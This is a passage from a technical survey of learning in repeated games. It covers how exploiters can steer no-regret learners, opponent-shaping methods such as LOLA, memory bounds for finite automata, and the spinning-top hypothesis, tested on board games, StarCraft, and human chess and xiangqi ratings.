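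Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that a learner can still be exploited when it has only noisy estimates of what its moves would have earned, as real learners often do. Under their conditions, an exploiter that repeats one fixed strategy gains at most a constant total, but one that alternates between strategies can gain in proportion to the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, that sum grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the exploiter's total gain can grow forever while its gain per round shrinks towards zero.

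### Steering a learner in a general-sum game

The inequality assumes a zero-sum game, in which the exploiter's gains equal the learner's losses. In a general-sum game, low regret limits the learner's shortfall but puts no comparable limit on what the exploiter earns.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compared the exploiter's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn in a single round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner choose a best response, with ties broken in the exploiter's favor. The Stackelberg value is never lower than the exploiter's payoff at a Nash equilibrium, and is often higher. They proved that an exploiter can average arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated action, that is, no action that some alternative always matches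 or beats.

Against some learners the exploiter can do better still. In the following version of their example, the exploiter's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. To earn 2, the exploiter must play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle. Suppose the learner starts with Left and always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. The exploiter overcomes this problem by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

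| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The exploiter earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 points in each of the last 450, an average of 0.9 per round. This average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks toward zero. The learner finishes with zero points and has no regret, because it would also have finished with zero if it had played Middle or Right throughout. Middle would have earned it 1 point in each of the last 450 rounds, but the learner didn't switch because of the losses Middle would have made in the first half.

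Randomised learners behave in almost the same way if they are mean-based, which means that they rarely choose an action whose past total is far behind the best. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. No swap regret is a stronger requirement, under which a learner must do about as well as if it had replaced any one of its actions with another in every round where it played that action. The learner in the example fails this test, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have gained it 450 points. Deng and colleagues proved that an exploiter facing a no-swap-regret learner gets at most the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions.

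A mean-based learner's accumulated payoff totals determine what it will do next, and each of the exploiter's moves shifts those totals in a known direction, so the exploiter's problem is to choose the best path for them. Deng and colleagues conjecture that if the learner has $N$ actions, the best path has at most $N$ steps, which the exploiter either follows once or repeats at the same or a growing scale, the latter much like the lengthening cycles in Shapley's game. They left open how to compute this path. Strategizing against a learner may be computationally hard even with full knowledge of its rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves a hardness result by a reduction from Independent Set, a graph problem with no known efficient general algorithm.

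An exploiter that does not know the learner's payoffs must first infer them from its responses. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers learners that set themselves a regret budget and use it to hinder this exploration.

### Choosing a learning rule as a move

If some learning rules are easier to exploit than others, choosing a rule becomes a strategic decision. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) models this choice as a meta-game in which each player picks an algorithm and receives the average payoff it earns against the other player's algorithm. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) also lets players pay each other, which changes the payoffs the other side learns from.

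Faster learning is not always an advantage in the larger game. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two firms that can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 9 and leaves the rival with −3. A firm earns more at the low price whatever its rival charges, so both algorithms move towards it. A firm might therefore want a fast algorithm, but each algorithm lowers its price faster when the other has already done so.

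Suppose both firms start at the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1. Solving the equations in the example gives how much more total profit the first firm makes than it would have if both prices had been low from the start.

| First firm's learning rate | Total extra profit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| Immediate switch | 5.0 |

A firm that switches at once gains the most at first, but the rival then abandons the high price sooner. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports a related effect in simulations of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. For two of the types of pricing strategy it tested, higher learning rates tended to benefit the opponent more.

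The players may also keep revising their choice of algorithm. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) models two deployers who each choose a language model to play for them and adjust that choice after each round. Their selection rule is therefore also a learning rule, which a rival could try to exploit.

### Agents built to exploit learning

Chang and Kaelbling's *Playing is believing* (2001) classifies learning agents by the strategies they can use and the beliefs they can form about opponents. The paper's agent, PHC-Exploiter, targets opponents that use policy hill-climbing (PHC), a rule that moves a little probability each round to the action that currently looks best. The opponent's strategy therefore drifts slowly in a predictable direction. PHC-Exploiter estimates that strategy and its speed of change from recent moves. It plays a pure best response while it is winning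 and adjusts more gradually once it is losing. It gains while the opponent is catching up. Chang and Kaelbling claimed only that it "seems to" earn at least the equilibrium payoff on average. An agent that recognised its long runs of a single move could easily exploit it.

PHC-Exploiter reacts to an opponent's learning, whereas an agent trained with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster and colleagues, 2017), or LOLA, tries to direct it. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the adjustable parameters of the two agents' strategies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes its parameters in the direction that raises its return against the opponent's current strategy. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent is about to take one such ordinary step, of size $\eta$, and takes account of how its own change would alter that step:

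$$\Delta\theta^1 \propto \nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how the agent's return changes with the opponent's parameters, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how the opponent's learning direction changes with the agent's parameters.

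Each LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. In matching pennies the mistake does no harm, because the extra term pulls both players' probabilities towards 50%. If all step sizes are 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% a round, while for two ordinary learners it grows at that rate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents with simple strategy tables learn tit-for-tat, cooperating with high probability if the other has just cooperated and defecting if it has defected. This is better for both than mutual exploitation would be. With the payoffs listed in *LOQA* (2024), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3.

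The mistaken assumption does cause trouble elsewhere. In one example, two agents choose effort levels $x$ and $y$, and receive $2x-(x+y)^2$ and $2y-(x+y)^2$ respectively. Two ordinary learners with equal starting levels stop when their total effort reaches 1, and both break even. Two LOLA agents with $\eta = 0.1$ increase their effort further because each expects the other to back down. They stop at a total of 1.25, where each loses about 0.31. *COLA* (2022) calls such behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to the other's attempts to shape it. LOLA can therefore push agents away from stable points where ordinary learners would have stayed.

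Later methods correct this in different ways. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) blends LOLA with look-ahead, a more cautious rule with strong convergence guarantees. *COLA* looks for a pair of update rules in which each agent correctly predicts the other's next step. Making one agent assume that its opponent uses LOLA would leave the same problem one level higher, since the opponent might make the same assumption.

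Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij used simulations, published in 2013, to study the value of adding such levels. Their simplest agents predicted opponents from past behaviour alone. Others also worked out what an opponent would do if it made such predictions about them, and so on up the levels. One or two levels gave agents a clear advantage over less sophisticated opponents, but further levels added little. Rock-paper-scissors limits the useful depth, because an agent that reasons three steps further than another chooses the same move. A deeper level also helps only if the agent is right about how deeply its opponent reasons.

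### Why two agents cannot both predict each other

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule, and optimise given those beliefs, will eventually predict each other's play if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player assigns some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using.

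John Nachbar argued from 1997 onwards that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player in a version of matching pennies believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and tries to estimate it. Whenever the estimate makes one side of the coin even slightly better, the player chooses that side for certain. Both players therefore show heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, a kind of strategy that neither believed possible.

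Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) removed the restriction to particular beliefs. In their example, the prizes in matching pennies are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other values them. The argument for players who care only about the current round goes as follows.

1. If one player is certain to show heads, a good predictor on the other side knows this and chooses its best reply for certain. The first player, if it also predicts well, would then want to change. No pair of certain moves is consistent with good predictions on both sides.
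2. At least one player must therefore intend to randomise.
3. An optimising player randomises only if both options have exactly the same expected payoff. Given the history of play, the player has one particular prediction, and its tastes would have to balance the options exactly at that prediction.
4. If tastes can take any value in some interval, the probability of such an exact balance is zero.

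So at least one player must be predicting badly. J. S. Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for short-sighted players, and Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. Their theorem covers games whose payoffs include small random amounts, drawn once before play begins and known only to the player concerned. Whatever the players believe and however they learn, some player's prediction errors do not die away, and play does not come close to equilibrium in the long run. According to the published abstract, substantial errors occur in a positive fraction of rounds, which is a weaker claim than the "almost every time period" of an earlier version.

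The theorem still allows average behaviour to settle down, as it does under fictitious play in matching pennies. The third step of the argument also requires players to optimise exactly. It would not apply to a player that accepted tiny losses, because that player could randomise whenever two options were nearly equal. For exact optimisers, the theorem rules out a contest in which both sides become reliable predictors, so lasting exploitation requires some asymmetry between them.

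### The memory needed to exploit a simpler opponent

One player may have more memory than the other. Theorists often represent a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move and, for each move the opponent might make, the next state. Players choose their automata before the game, possibly at random, and the automata then play deterministically.

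Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how many states an exploiter needs to profit from an opponent limited to $n$ states. If the exploiter has $Q(n) \geq n$ states and

$$\frac{\ln Q(n)}{n} \to 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty,$$

the value of the repeated zero-sum game approaches that of a single round. Having a thousand times as many states, or even $n^{100}$, therefore brings no lasting advantage once $n$ is large.

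The defender achieves this by choosing a random sequence of $n$ moves before the game and repeating it forever. Suppose the game is matching pennies and the sequence has 1,000 moves. The exploiter's state at the start of each pass determines how it will play during that pass, so each state gives one plan. Any such plan is right about half the time on average, and the chance that it is right in at least 60% of the 1,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. Even if the exploiter has a million states, the chance that any of its plans reaches 60% is at most about 0.2%.

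Ben-Porath also proved that an automaton with more than $e^{c\,n\ln n}$ states, for some constant $c$, can do as well as if it knew each of the opponent's moves in advance. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the exact threshold on an exponential scale. If the players have $|I|$ and $|J|$ possible moves, an exploiter needs about

$$\min(|I|,|J|)^n$$

states to achieve this in every such game. In matching pennies that is $2^n$. With $2.001^n$ states, the exploiter's average payoff approaches 1 point a round, and with $1.999^n$ it stays slightly below. The transition is gradual: by the bound behind their result, an exploiter with $1.1^n$ states can guess right at most about 71% of the time when $n$ is large.

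Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied the same game under a different name, with the stricter requirement that the exploiter win all but a finite number of rounds against every $n$-state opponent. The exploiter needs at least nearly $2^n$ states, and $2^n$ times some power of $n$ is enough. The lower bound holds because the exploiter must eventually enter a loop that reproduces the opponent's sequence. There are about $2^n/n$ sequences that differ by more than their starting point, each needs its own loop of at least $n$ states, and the loops cannot share states. Exploiting an opponent with 10 states therefore takes roughly a thousand states or more, and exploiting one with 20 takes about a million.

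These figures are large because the exploiter does not know the defender. If it has the defender's complete design, $n$ states are enough. If it knows everything except the defender's starting state, $n^2$ are enough.

Another way to limit a player's memory is to let it see only the last $n$ rounds. Lehrer proved in 1988 that the exploiter again gains nothing in the limit unless its recall is exponentially longer than its opponent's. A player that looks back $n$ rounds can follow a sequence that takes about $2^n$ rounds to repeat, so an exploiter with slightly longer recall still sees no repetition. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the long-run value of such games in terms of the players' recall and the length of play.

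### What the memory results imply for escalation

If both sides in a zero-sum game double their number of states every year, the exploiter falls further and further behind, because each state the defender adds doubles the number the exploiter needs. If both sides use their states well, payoffs return to the equilibrium value and neither side gains from more memory. The theorems therefore give little support to the idea that exploitation must lead to an escalating contest.

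But the number of states is a poor measure of how much memory a computer needs. A machine with $n$ bits of memory can be in $2^n$ states. A program with a little over 1,000 bits could record the defender's 1,000-move sequence during the first pass and then win every round. The defender also needs 1,000 bits to store its sequence. So against a defender that repeats a fixed sequence, the exploiter needs exponentially more states but only about the same amount of storage, and a contest over longer sequences could well continue. Defenders that react to the exploiter's moves are harder to identify. In Makarov's construction, the exploiter tries one guess after another and loses a round for each mistake, and Neyman and Spencer leave open how long a smarter player needs before it can predict its opponent.

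Instead of storing longer sequences, a defender in matching pennies can toss a fair coin each round, which requires no memory. But randomness may be scarce, and *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that an opponent can exploit a player who uses too little of it in a zero-sum game, though usually not in a general-sum game. Computers can stretch a short random key into a long sequence that no feasible computation is known to predict. Another defence is memory that grows very slowly. In *Growth of Strategy Sets*, Neyman and Okada proved that a player who can look back at least $K\log t$ rounds at round $t$, for some constant $K$, can secure its equilibrium payoff even against an opponent who remembers everything.

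These defences protect only a player that accepts the equilibrium payoff and knows a strategy that guarantees it. In large games, where nobody can compute the equilibrium exactly, even a player that seeks only that payoff may be exploitable.

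## Measurements of how cyclic real games are

The theorems about learners take the payoff table as given, and many use small, entirely cyclic tables like that of rock-paper-scissors. Most games people play for pleasure are larger and also reward skill. A chess grandmaster beats a beginner whatever style either prefers. Whether learners cycle in such a game depends partly on how cyclic the game is. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing the results of many programs, or of groups of rated players.

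### Ratings and the cyclic remainder

Suppose three programs play each other many times, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A beats B by an average of 0.6 points a game, B beats C by 0.6, and C beats A by 0.2. The last column averages each row, counting a program's result against itself as zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.133 |
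| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.133 |

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every zero-sum game in which both players choose from the same strategies splits into a rating part and a cyclic part:

$$\phi(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + c(i,j), \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\phi(i,j), \qquad \sum_j c(i,j) = 0.$$

Here $\phi(i,j)$ is what agent $i$ earns against agent $j$, and $n$ is the number of agents. The ratings $r_i$ are the row averages of $\phi$, and the cyclic part $c$ is what remains after the ratings are accounted for. Each agent's gains and losses in $c$ sum to zero.

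For the three programs, the ratings alone predict that A beats B by 0.133, B beats C by 0.133 and A beats C by 0.267. A actually beats B by 0.6, and B beats C by 0.6, each 0.467 more than predicted. C is predicted to lose to A by 0.267 but wins by 0.2, which is also a difference of 0.467. Subtracting the predictions from the results therefore leaves a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each win is by 0.467.

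The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the whole table. Each part's share of the total gives a rough measure of how cyclic the table is. The squares of the three results sum to 0.76. The ratings contribute 0.107 of this and the cycle 0.653, so the ratings account for only 14%.

The split depends on both the game and which programs take part. If a second copy of C joins, A's average falls to 0.05 and B's rises to 0.15, so B overtakes A even though no program has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also describe a population by the set of all mixtures of its rows, which has the same shape with or without the duplicate.

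The scale matters too. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

Suppose three players have ratings 400 points apart. Each beats the next one down 91% of the time, and the first beats the third 99% of the time. The odds are 10 to 1, 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. The logarithms of the first two add up to the logarithm of the third, so ratings fully account for the results. If the results are instead measured as win probabilities minus one half, they are 0.409, 0.409 and 0.490. The first two no longer add up to the third, and fitting ratings to these values leaves a cyclic remainder of 0.109 for each pair. No weaker player is favored over a stronger one, so the remainder is not evidence of a strategy cycle. It appears only because nobody can win more than 100% of the time.

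A game can fit Elo poorly without containing a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C 55% of the time, no set of Elo ratings fits the results, but the players still rank A, B, C. They form a cycle only if A beats C less than 50% of the time. Elo can't represent a cycle, because it always favours the higher-rated player. People who disagree about how much Elo ratings miss may therefore be measuring different things. An error in the size of A's advantage makes forecasts less accurate, but learners can profit from returning to an abandoned strategy only if Elo favours the wrong player.

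### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the purely cyclic case with what they call the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc centred on the origin, and an agent at $v = (v_1, v_2)$ earns

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$$

against an agent at $w$. This is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. An agent therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, loses to those less than half a turn clockwise, and draws with any that are directly opposite. Over the whole disc these results cancel, so every agent has a rating of zero.

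In a disc of radius 1, three agents spaced evenly around the edge form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. For three agents halfway to the centre, the margin is only 0.22. An agent at the centre draws with everyone, which makes it the equilibrium.

Suppose a learner starts at the edge and always switches to the best response to its latest version. The best response is a quarter turn clockwise. Each new version beats the previous one by 1, draws with the version two back and loses by 1 to the version three back. The fifth version is the same as the first.

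The same formula can also describe a game of pure skill. If the agents lie on a straight line at the points $(r, 1)$, the payoff is the difference between their values of $r$. So whether a game is cyclic depends on whether the agents surround the centre or line up to one side of it. Any table of results is a sum of disc games in which each agent has a separate position in each disc. Balduzzi and colleagues find that a few dimensions are enough to describe many games in practice, but a cycle of 100 agents in which each beats the next and draws with all the others requires 49 discs.

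### The spinning-top hypothesis

In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and co-authors at the AI company DeepMind proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy have a common structure. If all of a game's strategies are stacked by strength, and the width of the stack at each height represents the amount of cycling there, the stack looks like a spinning top. A few strong strategies at the top are beaten by hardly anything. A few at the bottom lose to nearly everything, which is hard to do except on purpose. The many strategies in between are similar in strength and counter one another.

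Czarnecki and co-authors base their argument on what keeps players interested. Players want practice to improve their results, which requires a strong skill component. They also want a variety of styles, each good against some and bad against others, as with chess openings. The researchers expect style to matter less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill.

If the hypothesis is right, a learner of middling strength can cycle for a long time, because every habit it acquires has many counters. If it gets past this stage, fewer and fewer strategies can beat it. A contest could therefore begin with cycling and end in convergence, with the hardest part in the middle.

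### Long cycles built from signals

The first support for the wide middle is a theorem about games with more than one move. A game is $n$-bit communicative if each player can use its moves to send the other $n$ bits of information while a win and a loss are both still possible. For any table of wins, draws and losses among $\lfloor 2^n \rfloor$ strategies, such a game contains strategies that produce exactly those results.

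The proof constructs the strategies. With two bits, for example, there are four of them, numbered 0 to 3.

1. Each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its own number in binary.
2. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. It looks up the pair of numbers in the table, which all four strategies contain.
4. Both players then make whatever moves lead to the result in the table, which usually means that one of them loses on purpose.

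Since any table will do, one can choose a table in which each strategy beats all lower-numbered ones, except that 0 beats 3. Then 3 beats 2, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, and 0 beats 3.

Czarnecki and co-authors calculated that tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative. It therefore has strategies that produce every possible 47-by-47 table of results, including cycles of length 47. Rock-paper-scissors allows no communication, because the first move settles the result.

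The calculation for Go covers only games in which each player fills its own half of the 19 × 19 board, placing 180 stones in an order that encodes the message. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits. After these 360 moves the board always looks the same, with only the centre point empty. Black then resigns if the table assigns it a loss, and otherwise plays in the centre and wins. Go therefore has cycles of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, a number with 302 digits. In a fast computer game such as StarCraft, tiny movements of a character could carry 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

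These are lower bounds on what the rules permit, and the strategies are contrived. Czarnecki and co-authors acknowledge that people are unlikely to play them, since they aim neither to win nor to lose. A learner rewarded for winning would soon stop resigning winning positions, and that alone would break the cycle. The theorem also does not establish that the ends of the top are narrow. As evidence for that, the paper recalculates the bound using only tic-tac-toe strategies that search a given number of moves ahead, and the bound falls quickly as the search gets deeper. But this shows only that the construction guarantees shorter cycles among stronger players, and other cycles could remain.

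### Nash clustering

To measure the width at each level, Czarnecki and co-authors introduced Nash clustering, which sorts the strategies in a payoff table as follows.

1. Find an equilibrium of the whole table and put every strategy that it uses in the first cluster.
2. Remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of what is left, and put the strategies it uses in the second cluster.
3. Repeat until no strategies remain.

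If there are several equilibria, the procedure picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads its probability most evenly. This equilibrium is unique, so a given table always produces the same clusters.

The following table gives what the row strategy earns against the column strategy.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
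| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A beats everything else, so playing A is the only equilibrium and A is the first cluster. Of the remaining five, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. An equal mixture of these three earns an average of 1/3 against E and 1 against F, so the equilibrium uses neither E nor F, and the second cluster is B, C and D. E beats F, so E is the third cluster and F is the fourth. The cluster sizes are 1, 3, 1 and 1, which form a spinning-top shape on a very small scale.

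The order applies to whole clusters, not to every pair of strategies. For instance, E beats B even though E is in a lower cluster. The paper proves that if each side may mix the strategies in its own cluster, the higher cluster earns at least zero. Some cycles also run between clusters, as when E beats B, B beats C, and C beats E, so the researchers also count the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy as a second measure. Longer cycles take too much computation to count in large tables.

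Cluster size matters for training because of another theorem in the paper. If a population of opponents includes a complete cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. Such a strategy earns more than zero against any mixture of the cluster's members. At an equilibrium, no strategy still in the table can earn more than zero against the equilibrium mixture, so the new strategy must have already been removed from the table when the procedure chose that cluster.

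In the example, a learner that trains only against B might settle on E, which beats B but is one cluster lower. Only A is good enough against B, C and D together. Self-play against the latest version is therefore enough when every cluster has one member, but larger clusters require population training, in which the learner faces varied opponents.

The theorem guarantees only one step of improvement. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that the next population may not include a complete cluster, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody can list the clusters of a large game in advance, because that would require searching the whole game, which would solve it.

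### The experiment on nine games

Even tic-tac-toe has about $10^{567}$ pure strategies that behave differently, too many to compute a full payoff table, so Czarnecki and co-authors worked with samples of strategies. They studied eight small board games and the computer strategy game StarCraft II. The board games were tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards.

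For each board game, the researchers created 2,000 agents from standard search programs. Most looked between zero and nine moves ahead, and some estimated the value of moves by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 games. To fill in the lower part of the spinning top, 900 of the agents searched for ways to lose. Each setting had 50 versions with different random seeds, which determined their moves when the search was inconclusive. Each pair of agents played twice, taking turns to move first. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game on average.

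In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest ends. Even in Go on a 3 × 3 board, the strongest cluster had more than one member.

The researchers then tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the $k$ weakest agents. At each step they replaced the oldest agent with the weakest one that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled without getting much stronger. Larger ones improved more before they began to cycle. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, the population almost always reached the best agents in the table.

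This test is looser than the theorem, which requires the new strategy to beat every member. Suppose the population consists of B, C, D and two copies of F from the table above. E beats B and both copies of F and loses to C and D, so it wins on average and qualifies, even though it belongs to a lower cluster than B, C and D. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that variety helps, but it does not confirm the theorem's exact condition.

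How the agents were chosen may also have contributed to the narrow ends. The seed affects play only when the search stops before the end of the game. Agents that search three moves ahead often fall back on random choices, so their 50 versions differ. In tic-tac-toe a nine-move search always reaches the end, so all 50 versions should play alike, and the researchers then removed the duplicates. There are many ways to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, but this method finds very few of them, so a sample drawn in another way might have a wider top.

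The StarCraft measurement has a different problem, because its 900 agents came from AlphaStar's training league, in which DeepMind trained new agents to beat earlier ones. The bottom of the shape was narrow even though none of the agents tried to lose, because the later agents had all trained against the first ones. Czarnecki and co-authors say that this result describes AlphaStar's agents and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

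Random numbers can also produce the spinning-top shape. The paper includes a simple model of a game of skill in which each agent gets a random rating, and each result is the difference between two ratings plus an independent random amount. Most ratings lie near the middle, where the differences are small and the random amounts often reverse them, so the clusters are largest there. An observer who finds a spinning top has therefore not necessarily found playing styles that counter each other, since chance variations in the results would look much the same.

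The "parity game" is small enough to analyse without sampling. Two players take turns and can see a single bit that starts at 0. On each turn a player may flip the bit, leave it alone, or end the game by naming the bit's value, and a player who names it correctly wins. Each player has three turns and must answer by the last. The game has 161 pure strategies, and analysing all of them gives a spinning top with clusters of up to 40 strategies. The signalling theorem guarantees only four-by-four tables in this game, so cycles can be far more common than the theorem implies. But the game was designed to have this structure, and the hypothesis is about games that people choose to play.

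Cluster size counts strategies but ignores winning margins, so it is also an incomplete measure of how much there is to exploit. In the disc game, three agents at the edge can form a cluster of three, and so can three agents halfway to the centre, but the agents at the edge win four times as much from each other. In a game where perfect play leads to a draw, the entropy rule also puts every unbeatable strategy in the top cluster, even if none of them counters another. The paper notes that a rule favouring the least even equilibrium would make the tops more pointed.

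### Games without the spinning-top shape

The study included games that were expected to give a different result. In a game with pure Elo ratings, a population of one is enough for steady progress to the top. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling. Any agent at the edge that beats some opponents loses to others, and there is no stronger region for a learner to move into.

Colonel Blotto is more interesting because it involves real decisions. Two players each distribute troops over several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. The version in the study had 10 troops and five fields, which allows about 1,000 strategies. Suppose one player sends 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 troops to the five fields. An opponent that sends 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 loses the first field and wins the other four. Shifting the numbers one field over again beats the new arrangement in the same way, and the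 fifth shift restores the original arrangement.

A strong player must therefore vary the order of an allocation unpredictably, and five different numbers have 120 possible orders. In the experiment, the clusters kept growing towards the top. A Blotto player meets more counters as it improves, so the spinning-top argument for eventual convergence doesn't apply.

Czarnecki and co-authors attribute the difference to purpose: researchers created Blotto to study strategy, while people play the other games for enjoyment. But they also found a similar pattern in Kuhn poker, a three-card game analyzed with 64 pure strategies, and plenty of people enjoy full-scale poker, which also involves hidden cards and bluffing. The relevant difference may be whether a player has to be unpredictable. In tic-tac-toe, Go and Connect Four, everything is visible and players take turns, so a single fixed strategy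 can be optimal, whereas in Blotto and poker an opponent can exploit any fixed strategy. StarCraft is the only one of the nine games with hidden information, and its sample is the least representative.

### Results from human players

A search program that looks only a few moves ahead may be about as strong as a weak human player but play differently, so Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the analysis with games between people. They took 120,000 games a month from the online chess site Lichess for 2013 to 2020, about 11.5 million in total, and added games played in 2019 on the Free Internet Chess Server. They mention over one billion games in the abstract, far more than this sample contains.

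No two people play enough games against each other to fill a payoff table, so the researchers grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. The entry for two bands is the average score in games between their members, with both colours counted equally. If the data contained no games between two bands for one of the colours, the researchers used the score the Elo formula predicts.

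In every year and on both sites, the clusters were largest and three-way cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700. The largest clusters had about 50 members, and when Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the training experiment on these tables, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest bands.

The method has trouble distinguishing real cycles from those produced by chance. For two bands 10 points apart, Elo predicts an average difference of 0.029 points a game. The standard deviation of that average falls to 0.029 only after about 1,200 games. With fewer games, the lower-rated band will often come out ahead by luck, and any lead counts as a win, however small. A few such reversals are enough to create cycles. Replacing every real result with one drawn from the Elo formula and counting the cycles again would estimate how many arise by chance. Sanjaya and colleagues report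 no such comparison.

Filling in missing entries tends to produce the same shape. An entry calculated from Elo always favours the higher-rated band, so three bands whose entries are all calculated this way can't form a cycle. Games are most likely to be missing at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The analysis would therefore find less cycling at both ends even if chess were equally cyclic at every level.

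Averaging over a band can also hide real cycles. Suppose that among players rated 1500, attackers beat defenders, defenders beat positional players and positional players beat attackers. All three styles are in the same band, so the cycle doesn't appear in the table. The measurements could be too high because of chance or too low because of averaging, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

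The researchers also noticed that the most cyclic range is where most players are. They suggest that cycling may be one reason why people get stuck at a rating, since a player in this range faces many different counter-strategies and has to learn an answer to each. As evidence that players get stuck, they cite discussions on chess forums and the peak in the distribution of ratings. The peak is weak evidence, because every distribution has one and online sites typically give all newcomers the same starting rating. Tracking individual players would be a better test. If the explanation is right, people should improve more slowly when they enter this range and faster again once they leave it.

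In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to xiangqi (Chinese chess), using just over 10,000 games from an online platform. They too found the largest clusters at middling ratings, and the most three-way cycles among bands that won between 40% and 60% of their match-ups. With so few games, chance and missing entries affect the results more than in the chess study, so the agreement between the two studies adds little evidence.

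The xiangqi study also includes more direct evidence. The researchers had three successive versions of a program play each other, with at least 100 games per pair. The program was trained by self-play with the AlphaZero method, which combines a neural network with search. They report a cycle, but the printed figures are inconsistent, because they give "black" a 62% win rate against "red" and also give "red" a 63% win rate against "black". The second figure was probably meant for the remaining pair, "blue" against "black". Even with that correction, one link in the cycle rests on a 54% win rate. In 100 games between equal opponents, a given side will win at least 54 about a quarter of the time.

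Li and colleagues then trained a program, JiangJun, against a mixture of its earlier versions, weighted according to the equilibrium among them. It beat their standard AlphaZero program in 85% of games. To estimate exploitability, they trained a new opponent against each program. The opponent trained against JiangJun won 8.41% of its games, while the one trained against the AlphaZero program won 25.53%. This difference is consistent with self-play having left weaknesses that varied opponents would have exposed. But longer training can also make a program harder to beat, and a specially trained opponent gives only a lower limit on how often the best exploiter could win.

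## Repeated rock-paper-scissors played by people and programs

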